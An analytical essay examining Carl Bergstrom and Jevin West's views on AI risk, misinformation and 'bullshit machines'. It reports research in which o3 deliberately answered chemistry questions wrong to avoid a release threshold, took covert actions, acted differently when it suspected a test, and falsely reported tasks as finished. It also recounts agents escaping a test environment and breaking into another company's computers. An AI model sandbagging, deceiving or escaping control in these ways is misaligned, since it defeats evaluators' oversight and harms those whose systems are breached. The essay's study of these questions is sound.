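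In a public conversation in Sydney in November 2023, transcribed in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *The Art of Scepticism in a Data-Driven World* (2023), Bergstrom recalled that about ten years earlier he had begun to worry that misinformation could be "a very serious threat to humankind". He reasoned that people can't solve any of the problems they think of as existential threats without good information, and he listed climate change, extinction, pandemics, war and racism. The list doesn't include AI. It is also loose, since racism doesn't threaten the survival of the species.

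Bergstrom's underlying argument is more careful than the list. He treats bad information as something that makes other dangers worse. For example, a public that doesn't believe in a virus will do little to contain it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, calls this kind of thing an existential risk factor. On this view, chatbots could contribute to a catastrophe without causing one themselves. Bergstrom had this worry about a decade before ChatGPT, so it was not a response to language models.

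When his host asked about language models, Bergstrom described two camps. The optimists think people have built true thinking machines that are moving toward general intelligence and could give everyone a tutor like Plato. The pessimists think the machines are "stochastic parrots", which string together plausible text without understanding it. Bergstrom sided with the pessimists. His labels can be confusing because in debates about AI catastrophe, a pessimist usually expects AI to become extremely capable and then slip out of control. Bergstrom's pessimists expect the machines to disappoint as thinkers, and neither of his camps considers that a true thinking machine might be dangerous.

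He thought even disappointing machines could do harm. Anyone who can produce speech and writing on a massive scale has "tremendous power", he said, and a company that knows a great deal about its users could use that power to persuade each of them. Text scared him more than fake video. People had learned to live with doctored photographs and would probably adjust to fake video, but they respond to text as if a person were behind it. He had caught himself thanking a chatbot for its correct answers.

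He also admitted to a bad forecast. Computer scientists he worked with had told him for years that language models would soon have these abilities, and he had dismissed this as an old story. "Of course, I was completely wrong," he said. His mistake was about what the models could do, not how dangerous they were, but it gives him a reason to be cautious about dismissing the next forecast.

In the second lesson of the 2025 course, Bergstrom and West attribute the power of language models to "a superhuman ability to bullshit", which they call the models' greatest strength and "also their biggest threat". On 23 February 2025 they added the passage on invented news stories to the lesson on democracy, warning of an "existential risk to democracy". They use "existential risk" in its everyday sense, for something that could end a form of government, rather than in the specialist sense that the philosopher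 Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, for something that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Two weeks later they discussed a comment from a reader, Karen Hausdoerffer. In the *Changelog* entry of 7 March 2025, they write that people have always imagined artificial intelligences as "single sentient beings", as in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Star Wars* and *Wall-E*. They contrast these with real AI, which they describe as information systems that are everywhere and "subtly infiltrate human efforts to make sense of" the world. "Always" is too strong, because in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, people live underground and get everything, including their ideas, through one vast apparatus, and they die when it fails. The story also shows that a pervasive information system can be catastrophic.

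In April 2025 they also called o3's ability to locate photographs "rather frightening". Here they were afraid of a model that gets things right.

They have published little about risk since. The *Changelog*, which runs to mid-September 2026, has no entry on extinction warnings, proposals for a pause or that summer's security incidents. TWiT's *I See OJ and He Looks Scared* (2025) billed their appearance on a technology podcast that September as a conversation about keeping students sharp and skeptical. The abstract of Bergstrom's 2026 talk in Copenhagen is entirely about education. UW News' *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026), published by their university's press office on 16 September, contains interviews with five faculty members. Neither Bergstrom nor West is one of them, though three of the five teach at the Information School, where West is a professor.

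Bergstrom and West do not set out a position on AI catastrophe in the essay, the Sydney conversation or any of the dated additions to the course. They may still have an opinion. Bergstrom posted on Twitter and later on Mastodon and Bluesky, so he may well have said more in passing.

### Hype, priorities and impossibility

Bergstrom and West have said so little about AI risk that readers can easily credit them with views they haven't stated. Someone impatient with talk of an AI apocalypse may think that the warnings are hype, that present harms deserve priority, or that a catastrophe is impossible. These views are independent. For instance, a person can consistently believe that an AI catastrophe could happen and that some companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful.

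There is only slight evidence that Bergstrom and West regard the warnings as hype. Bergstrom and Ogbunu mention "fear-mongering" as something they don't want their own essay to do, but they don't accuse anyone in particular or argue that the fear is unfounded. When Bergstrom and West attack hype, their targets are promises, such as Sakana's automatic scientist or, in the lesson on the first-step fallacy, Amodei's forecast of machines that outdo people at nearly everything. Someone could extend the attack to companies that warn about their own products, since the warning also advertises the product, but Bergstrom and West don't make that argument in any of the remarks above.

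The claim that present harms deserve priority fits Bergstrom and West better. They have spent years on misinformation, carelessness in science and the effects of chatbots on students, but working on a subject doesn't mean ranking it above others. Their only ranking is the phrase "biggest threat" in the introduction to a lesson that defines bullshit, and they don't compare that threat with any other.

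Bergstrom and West's concerns also go beyond present harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes a growing conflict between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and people most concerned about the possible future risks of powerful systems. Bergstrom and West don't fit neatly into either group. Their fears about democracy and about personalized versions of reality are fairly speculative forecasts. They differ from the signers of the extinction statement mainly in foreseeing a disaster in which nobody dies but people can no longer agree on what is true.

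Nothing Bergstrom and West have said supports the claim that a catastrophe is impossible. The closest they come is doubting that language models can think and predicting that the current architecture has fundamental limits. Even if they are right about both, another technique could succeed where language models failed. Fears of catastrophe also don't depend on the machine being sentient or resembling the ones in *2001*, only on it being capable and badly controlled.

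### Whether a model can lead people away from the truth

In the second lesson of their course, Bergstrom and West write that language models couldn't lead anyone away from the truth "if they wanted to". The remark bears directly on AI catastrophe, though they wrote it for another purpose. If it were true, it would remove one of the main fears about advanced AI, that a model could hide its abilities or actions from the people who test it.

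The experiment by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic already counts against the remark. Evidence of that kind can be strong. For example, on a test of 20 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random will get about five right and will miss all 20 only about once in 315 tries, so a model that regularly scores zero is not guessing.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI published a broader experiment in September 2025. They looked for "covert actions," in which a model intentionally withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In one test, OpenAI's o3 was answering chemistry questions when it came across a document implying that models scoring above 50 percent would not be released. In its chain of thought, o3 wrote that it should deliberately get some answers wrong to stay below that limit. A score just under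 50 percent isn't below chance, so the researchers needed other evidence that o3 was holding back, such as its scores when it had no reason to.

Across 26 such evaluations covering more than 180 situations, o3 took covert actions 13 percent of the time and the smaller o4-mini 8.7 percent. The researchers then trained both models to read and reason about written principles against scheming before acting. The rates fell about thirtyfold, to 0.4 and 0.3 percent.

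Neither pair of figures is a good guide to everyday use. The researchers built the situations to tempt the models, so a person asking for a recipe should expect a rate far below 13 percent. The low rates after training may understate the problem, because the models often wrote that they suspected a test. When the researchers varied the models' awareness of being tested, covert actions became rarer with more awareness and more common with less. o3's stated reason for failing the chemistry questions is weaker evidence than its answers, since a chain of thought is often an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

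Researchers disagree about whether "deception" is the right word. A few months before Apollo and OpenAI published their research, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared such work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Those scientists relied heavily on striking anecdotes and credited the apes with more ability than the animals had shown. Summerfield's group sees the same habits in studies of AI scheming, and asks for better theory and less talk of human traits. The definition of a covert action is open to this criticism because it includes the word "intentionally".

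Other researchers define deception without reference to a mind. Peter Park and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. By this definition, o3 deceived its examiners if it gave wrong answers that made it look less able than it was, whether or not it intended to.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu had the same problem with "bullshit," which also seems to require an intention, and they attributed the intention to the developers. That doesn't work here, because OpenAI's engineers didn't want o3 to fail a chemistry test on purpose. If "deception" requires an intention, it would have to be the model's. Anyone who finds that implausible can still accept that the model had usable information about the right answer and that its output steered people away from it.

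Bergstrom and West could easily fix their sentence. Most chatbot errors, such as an invented reference or a wrong birthday, are guesses, and it is sensible to tell students that the machine isn't plotting against them. The stronger claim, that a model could not mislead people if it "wanted to", is wrong. The *Changelog* lists no revision of the second lesson.

### Unreliable systems that act

Bergstrom and West don't conclude that a machine which can't get its facts straight is too incompetent to be very dangerous, though that conclusion follows naturally from the phrase "bullshit machine". People who fear an AI catastrophe reply that an unreliable system can still do damage once it can act. In July 2026, for example, a large number of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

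Whether unreliability protects people depends on what has to go right for harm to occur. Some harms require a long plan to succeed, and each step is another chance to fail. The table assumes a 50-step plan in which one mistake ruins the attempt, and it treats attempts as independent.

| Chance that each step succeeds | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
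| 80% | 0.0014% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 61% | Over 99.9% |

A system that gets one step in ten wrong will almost never complete the plan on a given attempt. The comforting conclusion therefore holds if the system tries once, but not if someone runs a thousand copies. People in the middle row are protected because most attempts fail and somebody may notice before one works. They lose that protection if the failures look like ordinary errors or if no one is watching.

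Other harms need only one mistake, so unreliability is itself the danger. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destructive, has a 63 percent chance of doing something destructive at least once on any given day.

Agents also get better information than chatbots. Bergstrom and West write that language models have "no ground truth", which is a fair description of a model answering from memory about an obscure person's birthday. But an agent that tries a password finds out at once whether it worked, and can try another. As in formal mathematics, a computer checks each attempt, so systems that are bad at history may still be good at breaking into computers.

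In FOX 13 Seattle's *UW professor says real risk of artificial intelligence may already be here*, Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, says that agents may do the right thing 95 percent of the time, but nobody knows when the other 5 percent will happen. He also considers it very far-fetched that AI will kill everyone. His figure shows that unreliable agents cause damage, but much more argument is needed to show that they could cause extinction.

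Bergstrom and West's test from the lesson on poisonous mushrooms applies well to this part of the problem, as does their advice to be more cautious about AI-written code the more critical the system is. An agent often acts before anyone checks, so the chance of missing an error is close to one. By the same arithmetic as for the dog's papers, an agent that is wrong 5 percent of the time is worth using for a half-hour task only if its average error does less harm than losing ten hours of work. An agent that can reach a company's customer records could easily do more harm than that.

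This leads to the practical rule that AI systems should get only the access they need, which people on opposite sides of the argument also accept. In *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, Oren Etzioni (2026) recounts a debate with Tegmark, an MIT professor. They disagreed about whether that summer's breakout was the work of a rogue AI or a human error, but both accepted this rule and thought that corporate self-regulation won't work.

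Bergstrom and West's critique also bears on the question that divided the two debaters. If a chatbot that invents the population of Mars is behaving "exactly as it was designed to", as Bergstrom and Ogbunu put it, then responsibility for what an agent does would seem to lie with the people who built it and gave it access. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, similarly told UW News that she was less alarmed by a runaway AI than by companies running complex connected systems with few standard safeguards and little auditing. But "exactly as it was designed to" is a poor description of an attack that the company neither ordered nor expected, and Bergstrom and West have not said how they would describe it.

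Bergstrom and West's lesson on what chatbots claim about themselves also applies to supervising AI. One of the simplest covert actions that Apollo and OpenAI wanted to prevent was a model reporting that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Almost anyone would call that bullshit, and it matters more when the person reading the report is supposed to be supervising the model. Supervisors who follow Bergstrom and West's advice would ignore the agent's summary and check the record of commands it ran.

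The critique applies less well to the commands themselves, because bullshit is a kind of communication and an agent that deletes a database isn't trying to persuade anybody. It also doesn't cover systems that work well. Bergstrom and West warn mainly about machines that are wrong but sound right, and their remedy is to rely on them less. If developers fix the errors, that reason for caution disappears, but there is more reason to fear a capable system that is misused or that nobody controls. Bergstrom and West have touched on this concern only once, when they watched o3 identify a hotel room from a photograph.
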